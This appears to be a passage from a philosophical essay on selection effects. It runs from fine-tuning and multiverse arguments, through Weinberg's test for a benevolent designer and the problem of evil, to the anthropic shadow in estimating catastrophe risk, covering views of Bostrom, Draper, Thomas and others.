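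Bostrom replies that White has to treat our universe as special. Suppose we know only that some universe permits life, which supports the hypothesis that there are many universes. If learning that ours permits life removes this support, then learning that some other universe does would have to increase it, because our possible later degrees of confidence must average out to our current one. Bostrom sees no reason why it should matter which universe it is. He adds that White's assumption that the universes are independent may be false. In theories of inflation, for example, universes arise from a common background, so the properties of one can be evidence about the others.

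In *The Lottery Fallacy, Fine-Tuning, and the Multiverse*, Goff defends White's conclusion with an IVF case. You learn that before your conception the doctor resolved to fertilise the egg only if twenty dice all came up six, then rolled them. Goff thinks this gives you no reason to believe that the doctor did the same with other eggs, since rolls for other eggs could not have made your own birth more likely. You would have reason to believe there were many rolls if the doctor might have kept rolling for the same egg. But that would correspond to a universe whose constants changed repeatedly until they suited life, and in the standard theory each universe's constants are set only once.

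Goff is less sure about a case that the podcaster Steve Novella put to him. In it, the god Loki has just created you and says that he rolled twenty dice to decide whether to create a person. We are tempted to infer that Loki has tried many times, and Goff suspects this is because we slip into imagining repeated attempts to create *you*, when a different roll would have produced somebody else.

Hacking's diagnosis is correct for the prisoner. Someone who survives a squad that certainly shot to kill cannot infer that there were many other executions, because other executions would not have improved this prisoner's chances. A reporter whom the prison calls only when somebody survives can infer it, because any survivor would have prompted the call. The dispute about universes is over which of them we resemble. We are like the prisoner if no other universe could have contained us, but more like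 the reporter if all we can say is that somebody was bound to find themselves in a suitable universe.

### Weinberg's many big bangs and Collins's reply

The physicist Steven Weinberg did not need to infer many universes from fine-tuning, because he had reasons from physics for taking them seriously. In *A Universe with No Designer*, Weinberg (1999) first questions how much fine-tuning there is. A popular example is an excited state of the carbon nucleus, without which stars would make little carbon. Its energy could be raised by 0.06 million electron volts without significantly reducing the carbon supply. Weinberg thinks this margin should be compared with the 0.281 million electron volts that separate the state from a helium nucleus and a beryllium nucleus, which collide to form it. That makes the margin 21%, whereas it is under 1% of the 7.65 million electron volts that separate the state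 from the carbon nucleus's lowest energy.

Weinberg is more impressed by the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space. One would expect it to be far too large for matter to clump into galaxies. But in some theories of inflation, our big bang is one of a vast number, each with different constants. Most produce no life, and in those "there is no one to raise the question". Weinberg compares believers in a benevolent fine-tuner to people who marvel that God put us on Earth and not on Mercury. He adds that the measured value is just small enough to let galaxies form, which is about what we should expect if there are many big bangs with different constants. He also says that physicists don't yet know whether the constants vary from place to place.

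If Goff's reasoning is right, it also counts against Weinberg, because the chance that our universe would suit life would be just as small even if we knew there were countless others. The comparison with planets makes this hard to accept. The chance that Earth would have liquid water may also have been small, yet once we know how many planets there are, few of us feel that we need a designer to explain Earth's climate. One difference is that astronomers can observe other planets but not other universes.

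In *Science and Religion 2002*, the philosopher Robin Collins (2002) replies to a longer version of Weinberg's talk. Like Weinberg, he regards carbon as a weak example of fine-tuning, but he thinks other examples are much better. He puts the fine-tuning of the cosmological constant at one part in 10^53 or finer, and points out that halving the strong nuclear force would tear apart every atom except hydrogen.

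Collins's main argument is that whatever produces the universes also needs a designer, just as even a bread machine has to be well designed to make decent loaves. Weinberg's mechanism needs a field that drives inflation, and it needs gravity to obey Einstein's equation, because under Newton's theory the field would at best make space contract. It also needs a deeper theory that lets the constants vary widely. Superstring theory might allow this, but Collins notes that the leading alternatives permit only a dozen or so kinds of universe. Life also needs laws that the mechanism does not explain, such as the Pauli exclusion principle, without which there would be no complex atoms.

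If there is only one such mechanism, Weinberg cannot explain its suitability by pointing to failed ones that nobody observed. We are then back to a single prisoner and a single squad. But the prisoner's case was strong because accidental survival had a probability of 10^-24, and Collins has no comparable figure for a working generator of universes. He shows that a generator needs several ingredients, but not that a slight change in any of them would ruin it. Bostrom notes that a multiverse need not itself be fine-tuned, since small changes to its basic parameters might still leave life somewhere in it.

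The prisoner can also draw on experience that Collins and Weinberg lack. Nautilus' *The Argument for God Is Out of Tune* (2017) points out that we know a good deal about guns and the people who fire them, but have no experience of how universes begin. The prisoner could in principle have got the starting odds of one in a million from prison records. Schnall accepts that people's starting odds for a bodiless designer will depend on their upbringing and outlook, and so thinks that two reasonable people can agree on whether fine-tuning favours a designer and still disagree about whether there is one.

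### A designer who wants life

Weisberg defended the prisoner's inference against Sober, but in 2010 he found another fault in the argument from fine-tuning, one that does not involve a selection effect. Dorst and Dorst set out the premises of this objection in *Splitting the (In)Difference*. If a designer would be certain to create life, then the existence of life is some evidence of design. Weisberg asks whether we gain any more evidence of design by discovering that the laws are strict, meaning that few settings of the constants permit life.

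In a simplified example, there are two possible sets of laws, each with 1,000 possible settings of the constants. Under the strict laws only one setting permits life, and under the lax laws 500 do. If there is no designer, all 2,000 combinations of laws and settings are equally likely, so given that life exists, the probability that the laws are strict is 1/501. Weisberg holds that if all we know about a designer is that it will create life, we have no basis for guessing which of the 501 suitable combinations it would choose. The probability of strict laws is then also 1/501 with a designer. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so once we know that life exists, learning that the laws are strict adds no evidence for a designer.

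In *What fine-tuning's got to do with it* (2011), White replies that the assumptions Weisberg grants already make fine-tuning relevant. Dorst and Dorst develop a version of White's view in which a designer is equally likely to choose strict or lax laws, since it can adjust the constants afterwards to guarantee life. They compare the designer to a novelist, who controls the whole story and can have the hero overcome a hard challenge as readily as an easy one. Strict laws then have a probability of 1/2 with a designer and 1/501 without one, so finding that the laws are strict favours design by about 250 to 1.

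Bradley (2012), in *Weisberg on Design*, offers a different defence, that life supports design only *given* fine-tuning. In the example, life is 1,000 times more probable with a designer than without one if the laws are strict, but only twice as probable if they are lax. But on Weisberg's premise, a designer indifferent among the 501 combinations would rarely pick the strict laws, so finding that the laws are strict counts against design by about 250 to 1. Together the two effects favour design by about 4 to 1, exactly as much as the existence of life did before anyone knew about the laws.

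The disagreement therefore depends on how a designer would choose. Dorst and Dorst think we should be unsure, and they show that even slight uncertainty is enough to rescue the argument. In the example, someone who gives White's premise a 10% chance and Weisberg's 90% should still take strict laws to favour design by about 26 to 1. With fine-tuning of one part in 10^53, White's premise needs hardly any credence. But the calculation assumes a designer who wants to make life, and it cannot show that we should expect a designer to want this. Sinhababu (2016), in *Divine Fine-Tuning vs. Electrons in Love*, adds that a designer who wanted minds could have had them under any physical constants, by choosing different laws about which physical things have minds.

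Collins came to agree that the designer's motives cannot be left out. He concedes in *Design Defended* that fine-tuning does not support the bare hypothesis of a designer, because that hypothesis gives us no reason to expect a universe like ours. Adding a desire for life makes a universe with life probable, but so does adding a desire for our good, since we can't be well off without existing. Many other motives, including curiosity and cruelty, could do the same. If each makes life equally probable, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, so the existence of life does not favor either.

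Bernáth and Kodaj argue in *Evil and the God of Indifference* (2020) that the possibility of a morally indifferent creator is a serious problem for theism, as the blogger exapologist (2020) reported in *Intriguing New Paper on the Evidential Problem of Evil*. They say that fine-tuning can make God's existence virtually certain, despite the existence of evil, if the only alternative to a good God is a universe without a creator. If a morally indifferent creator is also an alternative, they argue, theism loses even if everyone accepts the fine-tuning.

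The missed shots are overwhelming evidence that the marksmen did not want to kill the prisoner, but they might have been merciful, bribed, or staging a mock execution to terrify the prisoner into confessing. The guards' behaviour over the following weeks would be better evidence of the marksmen's motive. Weinberg similarly proposes testing for a benevolent designer by asking whether life is better than we would otherwise expect.

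## Weinberg's argument against a benevolent designer

A designer who wanted life to exist need not have wanted living things to be happy. Weinberg discusses this point in the last part of *A Universe with No Designer*, which he first gave as a talk in Washington in April 1999. The New York Review of Books published a longer version that October, and an academic journal published the talk in 2001.

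### A test for benevolence

Any universe could be the work of some designer, since even a completely chaotic one could be the work of an idiot. Weinberg therefore asks only about a deity roughly like that of the traditional monotheistic religions, with some kind of personality and a special concern for life, human life in particular. He says the evidence for such a designer would be that life is better than we could expect on other grounds.

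Happiness alone doesn't meet this standard. Natural selection would have given animals some capacity for joy even without a benevolent designer, as an incentive to eat and breed. The leisure and ability to do science are harder to explain, and Weinberg grants that evolution may rarely produce them. But anyone who thinks about cosmic design lives where it has done so. He adds that the universe contains an enormous number of planets with only unintelligent life, and far more with no life at all, so we should not be surprised that a tiny fraction have produced thinkers.

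The longer essay, which appeared in Spanish in El Escéptico as *Un engaño ¿inteligente?*, compares us to lottery winners. A journalist whose job is to interview winners might come to believe that some special providence was looking after them, but should remember the far larger number of players who were never interviewed because they won nothing.

Another journalist could find the losing players, but nobody can interview the inhabitants of a planet where intelligence never evolved. The chance that failure is seen (s) is therefore close to 0 for planets. It is close to 1 for thinkers whose lives go badly, because people need a capable brain and some spare time to wonder about a designer, but they don't need to be happy. Much of the Book of Job, for example, is the complaint of a man covered in sores. The filter can explain why those who ask the question are intelligent, but it can't explain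 any happiness beyond what they need to ask it, so that extra happiness is fair evidence.

Weinberg says that being a physicist does not help him judge this evidence, so he speaks from his own experience. He puts his own happiness in the top 0.01% of humanity, but he saw his mother die painfully of cancer and his father's personality destroyed by Alzheimer's disease, and scores of his second and third cousins were killed in the Holocaust. He concludes that "signs of a benevolent designer are pretty well hidden."

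Weinberg argues only that the signs of benevolence are missing, not that evil proves there is no designer. To prove that, he would have to rule out every reason a designer might have for permitting evil. He discusses one such reason, free will, and asks whether cancer is an opportunity of free will for tumours. The evidence may support slightly more than he concludes. If a benevolent designer would probably have made life noticeably better than natural selection would, then finding no such improvement counts somewhat against that designer. How much it counts depends on what natural selection would have produced without help, and one family's history is a small sample.

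### The letters of January 2000

On 20 January 2000 the New York Review printed three letters about the essay, with Weinberg's answers. In one, Oakes, a Jesuit, mainly attacked a different passage, in which Weinberg said that believers cannot explain why there is one sort of God and not another. But Oakes acknowledged that the essay raised "weighty questions" about evil.

The sociologist Steven Goldberg asked how anyone would ever know that the universe had a designer. He thought that no observation could refute either side, except perhaps looking through a wormhole and seeing an alien child making universes with a chemistry set. In his view, Weinberg won the argument only because his explanation was simpler.

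Weinberg replied that his argument was "eminently falsifiable" and that a miracle or two would disprove it. He had told his audience in Washington that a bolt of lightning striking him down at the podium would refute everything he had said. Less dramatically, he said that if Earth were the only planet in the universe, and calculations gave any one planet no more than one chance in a million million of producing intelligent life, it would be difficult to understand our good fortune without supposing divine intervention. In fact, he said, there are at least a hundred billion billion stars, and a good fraction of them have planets. At those odds, even if only one star in a hundred had a single planet, we should expect about a million planets with intelligent life.

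Weinberg says that if Earth were the only planet, the fact that it supports life would be evidence of design, even though nobody could have observed a barren Earth. Nearly everyone says the same of the prisoner who survives the firing squad. Someone who held that we can never learn anything from an outcome whose opposite nobody could have observed would have to disagree. On Weinberg's view, we need no designer because there are so many planets, and the selection effect explains only why we find ourselves on one that supports life. This fits his remark in the talk that anthropic reasoning without a large number of worlds is "little more than mystical mumbo-jumbo".

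Neither of his examples would be evidence of benevolence, however. The lone planet would suggest a designer who wanted intelligent life, and the lightning bolt would suggest one who was listening and easily angered. To detect benevolence, we still have to ask how good life is.

The third correspondent, the poet Anthony Hecht, thought Weinberg had been fortunate rather than happy, because people cannot easily be happy while conscious of others' misery. Weinberg answered that he had mentioned his happiness only to avoid seeming to whine.

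### How good life would be if nobody had arranged it

Weinberg's test requires an estimate of how good life would be without a benevolent designer. We can't observe a sample of undesigned worlds, so any estimate has to come from reasoning about what different causes would tend to produce.

David Hume reasoned this way in part XI of his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). His character Philo lists four hypotheses about the causes of the universe: they are perfectly good, they are perfectly malicious, some are good and some malicious, or they are neither. Philo thinks the mixture of good and bad in the world is evidence against both perfect goodness and perfect malice. If good and malicious causes opposed each other, he would expect the laws of nature to be less steady than they are. He concludes that the causes are probably neither good nor malicious.

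Philo also notices that animals act both to get pleasure and to escape pain, and he sees no need for the pain. A thirsty animal could instead feel its pleasure decline and go to find water. Similarly, a malicious cause could have driven animals to water by varying degrees of pain and never let them enjoy the drink, so the pleasure they feel is evidence against such a cause. Survivorship bias does not undermine either inference, because creatures who felt only pleasure, or only pain, could presumably still survive and wonder about their maker. We find both pleasure and pain, as we should expect if whatever produced us had no concern for how we feel.

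Philo's list leaves out a possibility that another character, Cleanthes, has just proposed, a designer who is good but limited in power. The mixture of good and ill is much less surprising if there is such a designer than if there is a perfectly good one.

The philosopher Paul Draper restated Hume's reasoning in terms of probability. His 1989 paper *Pain and Pleasure* compares theism with the "hypothesis of indifference", the view that the condition of sentient beings on Earth does not result from benevolent or malevolent acts by any nonhuman person. If that hypothesis is true, we should expect pain and pleasure mostly to follow biological usefulness, and otherwise to be a by-product of useful systems. Pain warns an animal to protect an injured leg. A person dying of cancer has nothing left to protect, but natural selection has little power to remove the pain, because people dying of cancer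 have usually already had their children. A benevolent designer could have removed it, and nobody's existence depends on it. The death of Weinberg's mother is therefore better evidence for his argument than his own success is.

Draper's *Natural Selection and the Problem of Evil* (Internet Infidels, 2007) applies the same method to the number of creatures that flourish. Many sentient animals die before maturity, many others barely survive, and most of those that do well decline in old age. If naturalism is true, meaning that nothing outside nature affects it, then only natural selection could have built complex organisms, and natural selection requires some organisms to survive and reproduce less successfully than others. In a stable population, for example, a pair that produces 1,000 young in a lifetime leaves on average only two that live to breed.

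Draper argues that these facts are very surprising if a perfect God made the world. Nearly all sentient creatures could flourish, since many do and the rest usually differ from them only slightly. A perfect God would care as much as possible about their good and be in the best possible position to secure it. Theists may reply that God could also have worked through natural selection. Draper answers that God had many other ways to produce complex life, so theism gives us much less reason to expect natural selection. Free will doesn't explain most of the failures either, because fossils show that animals were failing to flourish long before humans existed.

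Survivorship bias has little effect on Draper's evidence, because an animal's early death usually leaves other observers alive. Someone who looked only at a family tree would get a very different impression, because every one of our ancestors, back to the first living things, survived long enough to reproduce.

A key question is whether God would care about each creature. Draper assumes so and expects few people to disagree, but the Stoic Balbus held that the gods disregard small matters, and he might have counted a tadpole among them. Draper gives no figure for his likelihood ratio, saying only that natural selection multiplies it "many-fold". He concludes that theism is very probably false if all else is equal.

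### A creator without moral concern

Fine-tuning could outweigh the evidence from suffering. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a good God would permit the evils we see and, given that, a 1% chance that God would fine-tune the constants for life. Suppose also that the constants would suit life by chance only once in 10^50. Someone who initially gave God a probability of 1% should then end up with odds of about 10^44 to 1 in God's favour.

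This calculation leaves out a morally indifferent creator. Some philosophers imagine a cosmic aesthete, an all-powerful being who wants a universe with every kind of beauty, comedy, tragedy and horror. The aesthete has as much reason as a good God to fine-tune the constants, so fine-tuning favours neither. But evils like those in our world have a probability of perhaps 95% if the aesthete exists, and 1% if a good God does. Someone who first thought the two equally probable should therefore favour the aesthete by 95 to 1.

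Miracles would also be weak evidence for a benevolent creator, because a creator motivated by aesthetics rather than benevolence might raise a man from the dead to watch a religion grow out of people's misunderstanding of it.

A believer can reply that the aesthete was far less probable than God to begin with. One argument is that an all-knowing being would know every moral truth, and anyone who knows that something is good has a reason to want it. An all-knowing aesthete without moral concern would then be impossible. But given the other figures above, a believer would need to be about 98% sure both that human well-being is objectively valuable and that moral knowledge motivates whoever has it. Someone who treated the two claims as independent and gave each a probability of 60% would be only 36% sure of both.

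A better reply is that the 95% comes from choosing the aesthete's tastes after looking at the world. If we know only that a creator has no moral concern, we can't say whether it would make tragedies, crystals or nothing at all. Adding a taste for tragedy makes our world probable under the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis more specific and so less probable to begin with. Draper illustrates this by pointing out that a collie in a red scarf is less likely to be behind a door than an animal of any kind. Weinberg similarly complains that religious theories are "infinitely flexible", since people can invent any kind of deity. His complaint applies equally to a good God whose reasons for permitting cancer were added to the theory to explain cancer.

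### Comfortable philosophers

The losers in Weinberg's lottery include people as well as barren planets. Metcalf argues in *Underestimating the Problem of Evil* that English-speaking academic philosophers probably think the world is better than it is, because their own lives are unusually good. The average American college teacher of philosophy or religion earned about $88,000 a year in 2021. Metcalf assumes that the most influential philosophers earn at least $100,000, which puts them near the top 10% of the world's population. People tend to assume that other lives resemble their own, and someone who faced war or famine every day would have a more realistic view.

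One objection is that people in poor countries are more religious than people in rich ones, when we might expect the reverse if comfort hid the problem of evil. Metcalf answers that religion does more for people who are badly off, which could mask the effect. He also cites research in which rich people were more likely to think that the poor deserve their poverty, and seemed to have more trouble with empathy. But someone can blame the poor for their suffering without underestimating how much they suffer. Metcalf does not measure what philosophers believe about the world's well-being, and they could also overestimate suffering by imagining a hard life as worse than the person living it finds it.

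His other argument concerns moral standards. Over the past few centuries, philosophers have mostly come to recognise more moral claims on us, from enslaved people, women and animals, and have become less willing to excuse rulers because of their authority. If this trend is progress and is still incomplete, then a morally perfect being probably has stronger reasons to prevent suffering than we now think. The same amount of suffering would then be stronger evidence against the existence of such a being.

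### Evil on other planets

Weinberg attributes our good luck to the vast number of planets. But if many of them have intelligent inhabitants, some of those inhabitants have probably suffered worse things than anyone on Earth. In *The Copernican Principle, Intelligent Extraterrestrials, and Arguments from Evil*, Ruhmkorff derives this from the physicist Richard Gott's "Copernican principle", which holds that we should treat our position among a group of observers as random when we know nothing about it. A tribe that discovers other tribes should doubt that its tallest member is the tallest person on the planet, and we should likewise doubt that the worst event in human history is the worst in the universe.

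Suppose that we rate the worst evil on Earth at 10 on some scale. The calculation gives each possible maximum for the whole universe, x, a starting probability proportional to 1/x. If our own worst evil is equally likely to fall anywhere up to that maximum, the chance of observing 10 is also proportional to 1/x. Multiplying the two gives probabilities proportional to 1/x² for every x of at least 10, and so

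P(the worst evil in the universe is at least x) = 10/x.

There is then an 80% chance that something at least a quarter worse has happened elsewhere, and a 50% chance of something at least twice as bad.

These figures come almost entirely from the assumed starting probabilities, since we have data from only one planet. The same method applied to height gives a 1% chance that some intelligent alien is more than 890 feet tall. Ruhmkorff agrees that this is absurd and says we should adjust the result for what we know, such as the effect of gravity on large bodies. We also know that creatures in too much pain would not survive to reproduce, and that a very bleak planet would be less likely to evolve intelligence. But our own history can only include disasters that humans survived, and other intelligent species may have died out in worse ones.

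The same reasoning implies that other planets contain greater goods than ours, so it gives us no reason to think the universe is worse on average. The reasoning matters only to people who think a perfect God would rule out certain evils however much good there was elsewhere. Some hold that God would make every life worth living. Others agree with Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* that no eventual harmony could justify the torture of a child. On views like these, a wider range of lives makes it more likely that at least one contains an evil God would rule out.

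The discovery of intelligent aliens would then be evidence against God, even if we knew nothing about how they lived. Ruhmkorff does not decide whether this connection is real or so absurd that it refutes the arguments that lead to it. In any case, the effect may be small, because a believer who has reconciled God with the Holocaust is unlikely to lose faith over an event twice as bad on a distant planet.

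### Goods that survival does not require

Theists can accept Weinberg's test and claim to pass it. Collins points out that many physicists, including Einstein, have found extraordinary beauty, elegance and harmony in the basic laws of physics. He thinks theism, unlike a mechanism for generating universes, explains this naturally.

The beauty of physical laws is the right kind of evidence here, because people could presumably live under ugly ones. A milder filter may still apply, since physicists find simple laws easier to discover than complicated ones and may have learned to admire the sort of equation that has worked before. It is hard to say how much of the beauty this explains. The greater difficulty is that a creator could make beautiful laws without caring about anyone. Few of the creatures living under these laws have ever been able to appreciate them, so a creator who cared only about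 beauty would have at least as much reason to make them beautiful as a good God would.

Music and friendship are more promising evidence of benevolence, since many more people enjoy them. Friendship is obviously useful to a social animal, but it is less clear why music gives so much pleasure. That pleasure might be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, just as pain in a terminal illness is a by-product of a system that usefully warns of injury. Anyone who counts the pleasure of music as evidence of benevolence should also count this useless pain as evidence against it.

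### Reasons beyond our understanding

Many theists reply instead with sceptical theism, the view that humans understand too little about God's possible reasons to tell whether the evils we see are strong evidence against God. They compare us to a small child who cannot see why a parent allows a painful operation, and argue that the gap between God and us is much greater than the gap between parent and child.

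Weinberg anticipates this reply, saying that if we are not yet convinced that God exists and are looking for signs of benevolence, we have only human standards to use. Draper adds that God might have unknown reasons to let animals suffer, but might equally have further unknown reasons to protect them. Unless we have grounds for thinking one more likely, we should judge by the reasons we do know, and those favour protecting the animals.

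Ruhmkorff objects that on this view no world could be bad enough to count against God. A sheltered child who learned about the atrocities of human history would gain no evidence against God's existence, and neither would a child in a far worse world.

Sceptical theism also threatens the argument from good outcomes. In the worked example at the start, a benevolent maker produces a good outcome with probability 0.9, and an indifferent maker does so with probability 0.1. Assume someone survives to see the outcome either way. If a benevolent maker might have reasons we can't grasp for permitting bad outcomes, we should raise the probability of a bad outcome under that maker above 0.1. Since the outcome is either good or bad, we must then lower the probability of a good outcome by the same amount.

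| Probability that a benevolent maker permits a bad outcome | A good outcome favours benevolence by | A bad outcome favours indifference by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If a bad outcome is no evidence against benevolence, a good outcome is no evidence for it, whatever numbers we start with. A more moderate sceptical theist does better in this example. If the probability of a bad outcome given a benevolent designer is 0.5, a bad outcome favours indifference by only 1.8 to 1, while a good outcome still favours benevolence by 5 to 1. But to hold this position, the theist must claim to know roughly how often God would have a hidden reason for permitting harm.

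A sceptical theist might instead treat harms and extra goods separately, and say that we can't tell whether God would prevent cancer but can tell that God would want us to have music. These judgements are logically compatible, but someone who says we understand God's reasons only when life goes well needs a further argument for the difference. Without one, a believer in a malevolent creator could just as reasonably say that music serves some cruel purpose beyond our understanding.

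Many believers do not base their faith on how well the world has gone, and they can adopt sceptical theism without this problem. Hume's Philo allows for this when he says, "The consistence is not absolutely denied, only the inference." He grants that someone already convinced of a perfectly good creator might find a way to reconcile that belief with the world's evils, but denies that anyone could arrive at the belief by looking at the world.

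## The survival of life on Earth and the absence of nuclear war

People who do not believe in a designer may still expect evolution to produce good outcomes. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes the Panglossian view that evolution's past success gives us good grounds for expecting it to keep leading in desirable directions. That success includes the development of life from simple replicators to creatures with minds, language and reason. Humans have also greatly lengthened their lives in the past few hundred years, and Bostrom counts cultural and technological change as part of the same record because it resembles biological evolution in some ways.

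Bostrom objects that much of this progress may have been luck, and that our position makes this hard to notice. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life emerges, it dies out before observers evolve who can wonder about its history. All such observers would then live on the remaining planets and see an unbroken record of success like ours. Bostrom concludes that the record does not support the optimistic hypothesis at all.

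Whether Bostrom is right depends on how we describe the evidence. His survival rate implies that 0.1% of living planets eventually produce thinkers, while a more optimistic hypothesis might put the figure at 90%. If the evidence is that *this* planet produced thinkers, it favours the optimistic hypothesis by 900 to 1. If it is only that *some* planet did, it favours neither, as long as there are enough living planets (ten thousand would do) to make thinkers almost certain on both hypotheses. Bostrom's conclusion requires the second description. Goff, who denies that other universes could make ours more likely to suit life, would presumably insist on the first.

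Bostrom spends most of the paper on a separate objection, that even a real trend might not continue. He imagines people who have copied their minds onto computers and buy specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, then their deciding. Those who keep doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient competitors, and eventually there may be great wealth but nobody conscious to enjoy it. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious, but competition leaves no room for music, games or friendship, and they spend their lives doing dull, repetitive work.

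Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He argues that our tastes spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and that they may not help people reproduce in future. They already fit modern conditions poorly, since a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to as many sperm banks as he could, and few men do.

This second objection has nothing to do with survivorship, so even a full record of every planet in the galaxy would not answer it. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces. So far that has included creatures who enjoy themselves, but selection has promoted their welfare only where it helped them reproduce.

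### The anthropic shadow

The selection effect also matters to people who estimate the risk of disasters, because they often do so by counting past ones. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, worked out how far this could mislead them in a simple case. In a given period, a huge volcanic eruption occurs with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Let P be 0.5 and Q be 0.1, and imagine 2,000 planets. On 1,000 of them there is no eruption. The other 1,000 have one, and people survive on 100. Of the 1,100 planets that still have people, only 100, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is one in two, which is 5.5 times higher. In general, the share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past is

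PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, coined the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that survivorship bias hides from us. An asteroid 100 km wide cannot have hit Earth in the last million years, since we are here, but they say this does not show that such impacts have a vanishingly small probability. If an eruption were certain to kill everyone, no survivor would ever find one in the record, however probable such eruptions were. They conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe us out.

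They apply this only to estimates based on Earth's own history. Astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids with telescopes and estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies. The Moon's craters also record impacts that did not affect life on Earth. This lunar record is of limited use because scientists cannot yet date large numbers of craters precisely, and most of the big ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

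Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, apply the idea to events that would destroy or permanently sterilise a planet. The most troublesome is vacuum decay, a speculative process in which space drops to a lower energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe where it had already happened. They argue that life's survival for nearly four billion years does not seem to rule out that such events sterilise the average cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, because we might just be extremely lucky.

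Tegmark and Bostrom avoid this problem by using the date of Earth's formation. If sterilising events were frequent, almost all civilisations would arise on planets that formed early, before disaster struck their region. Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they calculate that the average time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and at least 1.1 billion years at 99.9%. This also limits the risk from particle accelerators, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally and far more often, but it does not limit the risk from nuclear war.

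### Thomas's supervolcano

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record needs no correction for survivorship bias. In his model, each generation on Earth faces a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, a member of the nth generation, knows Q but not P, and learns from the geological record that eruptions have occurred with frequency f. Thomas thinks that if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to f.

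Thomas agrees that among survivors the frequency of past eruptions tends to understate P. But the fact that life has lasted n generations is evidence that P is low, and the two effects cancel. Suppose Q is 0.1 and Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations, so f is 1/11. If he applied Ćirković's correction, he would multiply f by 5.5 and conclude that P is 1/2. The table compares that value with 1/11.

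| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

Someone who tossed a biased coin eleven times and got one head would also favour a bias of 1/11 over 1/2 by 72 to 1. The formula shows why the danger to Jack makes no difference. The probability of k eruptions in n generations, all of them survived, is

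[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k.

The last factor, the chance of surviving k eruptions, does not contain P, so it cancels when we compare one value of P with another. Thomas illustrates this with a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. If the owner has already counted the heads, the dog's silence adds nothing to what the owner knows about the coin.

The factor of 5.5 applies when the rate is known and the frequency is to be predicted. A survivor who somehow knew that P was 1/2 should expect to find eruptions in about one generation in eleven. Jack knows the frequency and wants to infer the rate, so he would be wrong to apply the correction. Thomas compares this mistake to neglecting a base rate. A negative test can be strong evidence against a disease, but a patient who was almost certain to have the disease beforehand may still be likely to have it.

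If every eruption is fatal, Jack is bound to find none in his record. Thomas says Jack should still conclude that eruptions are rare, much as the prisoner who survives the firing squad should suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. To show that Jack's own danger is irrelevant, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions, and so would have existed whatever happened on Earth. When she learns how long Earthlings have lasted and how many eruptions they have had, she can plainly use both facts to estimate P. Jack has the same facts, and the only thing he knows that Jill does not is that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should affect the estimate.

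### Whether other planets would have supplied observers

Thomas gives another example that helps show where he and Bostrom disagree. A researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. The researcher can't infer anything about the diet from this, because ten such people could have been found even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten people on the diet at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence that the diet is healthy.

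Jill's Earth was her neighbour from the start, so it is like the people picked in their youth. If she had instead searched the galaxy until she found an inhabited planet, she would have learned as little from its long history as from the centenarians. In his argument about the 99.9%, Bostrom treats our planet as though something like this search had chosen it. Given enough planets, some inhabitants were bound to have a long past to look back on, as we do.

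In the forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), Toby Crisford could make the anthropic shadow argument work only by assuming that there are a great many inhabited planets and that each of us should reason as if drawn at random from the observers at our stage of their planet's history. The answer changes if we choose a different group. If we include people like Jill, whose planets were never in danger, then finding yourself on a dangerous planet is evidence that life on such planets often survives. If we include everyone who will ever live, we get the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be surprisingly early. Crisford points out that Bostrom himself has said conclusions of this kind are respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of group.

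Thomas would rather not start by imagining that we have forgotten who we are. He thinks that if you know a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should be 50% confident of heads, without first working out how many people would exist after each result. He admits that this is bound to be controversial. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that in ordinary statistics, the data we might have had instead are hypothetical, but in problems like this one, other observers may really have them. A defender of Bostrom could use this difference.

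Crisford's best argument is about how people should act. You pick one of two guns at random for a game of Russian roulette. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and must play again. If your survival is no evidence of which gun you have, you have no reason to prefer keeping it to switching. But players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about a one in 1,000 chance. A theory that leaves you indifferent between the guns is therefore a poor guide to risk.

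The number of planets Bostrom's argument requires depends on how unlikely survival is. A few thousand are enough for his 99.9% example. But if something sterilised the average region every 10,000 years, the chance that a given region would last four billion years is e^(−400,000), or about one in 10^173,718. Even if each of the hundred billion billion stars that Weinberg mentions had a planet, probably none would survive. Tegmark and Bostrom's warning therefore depends on the universe being infinite or having vastly more planets than that.

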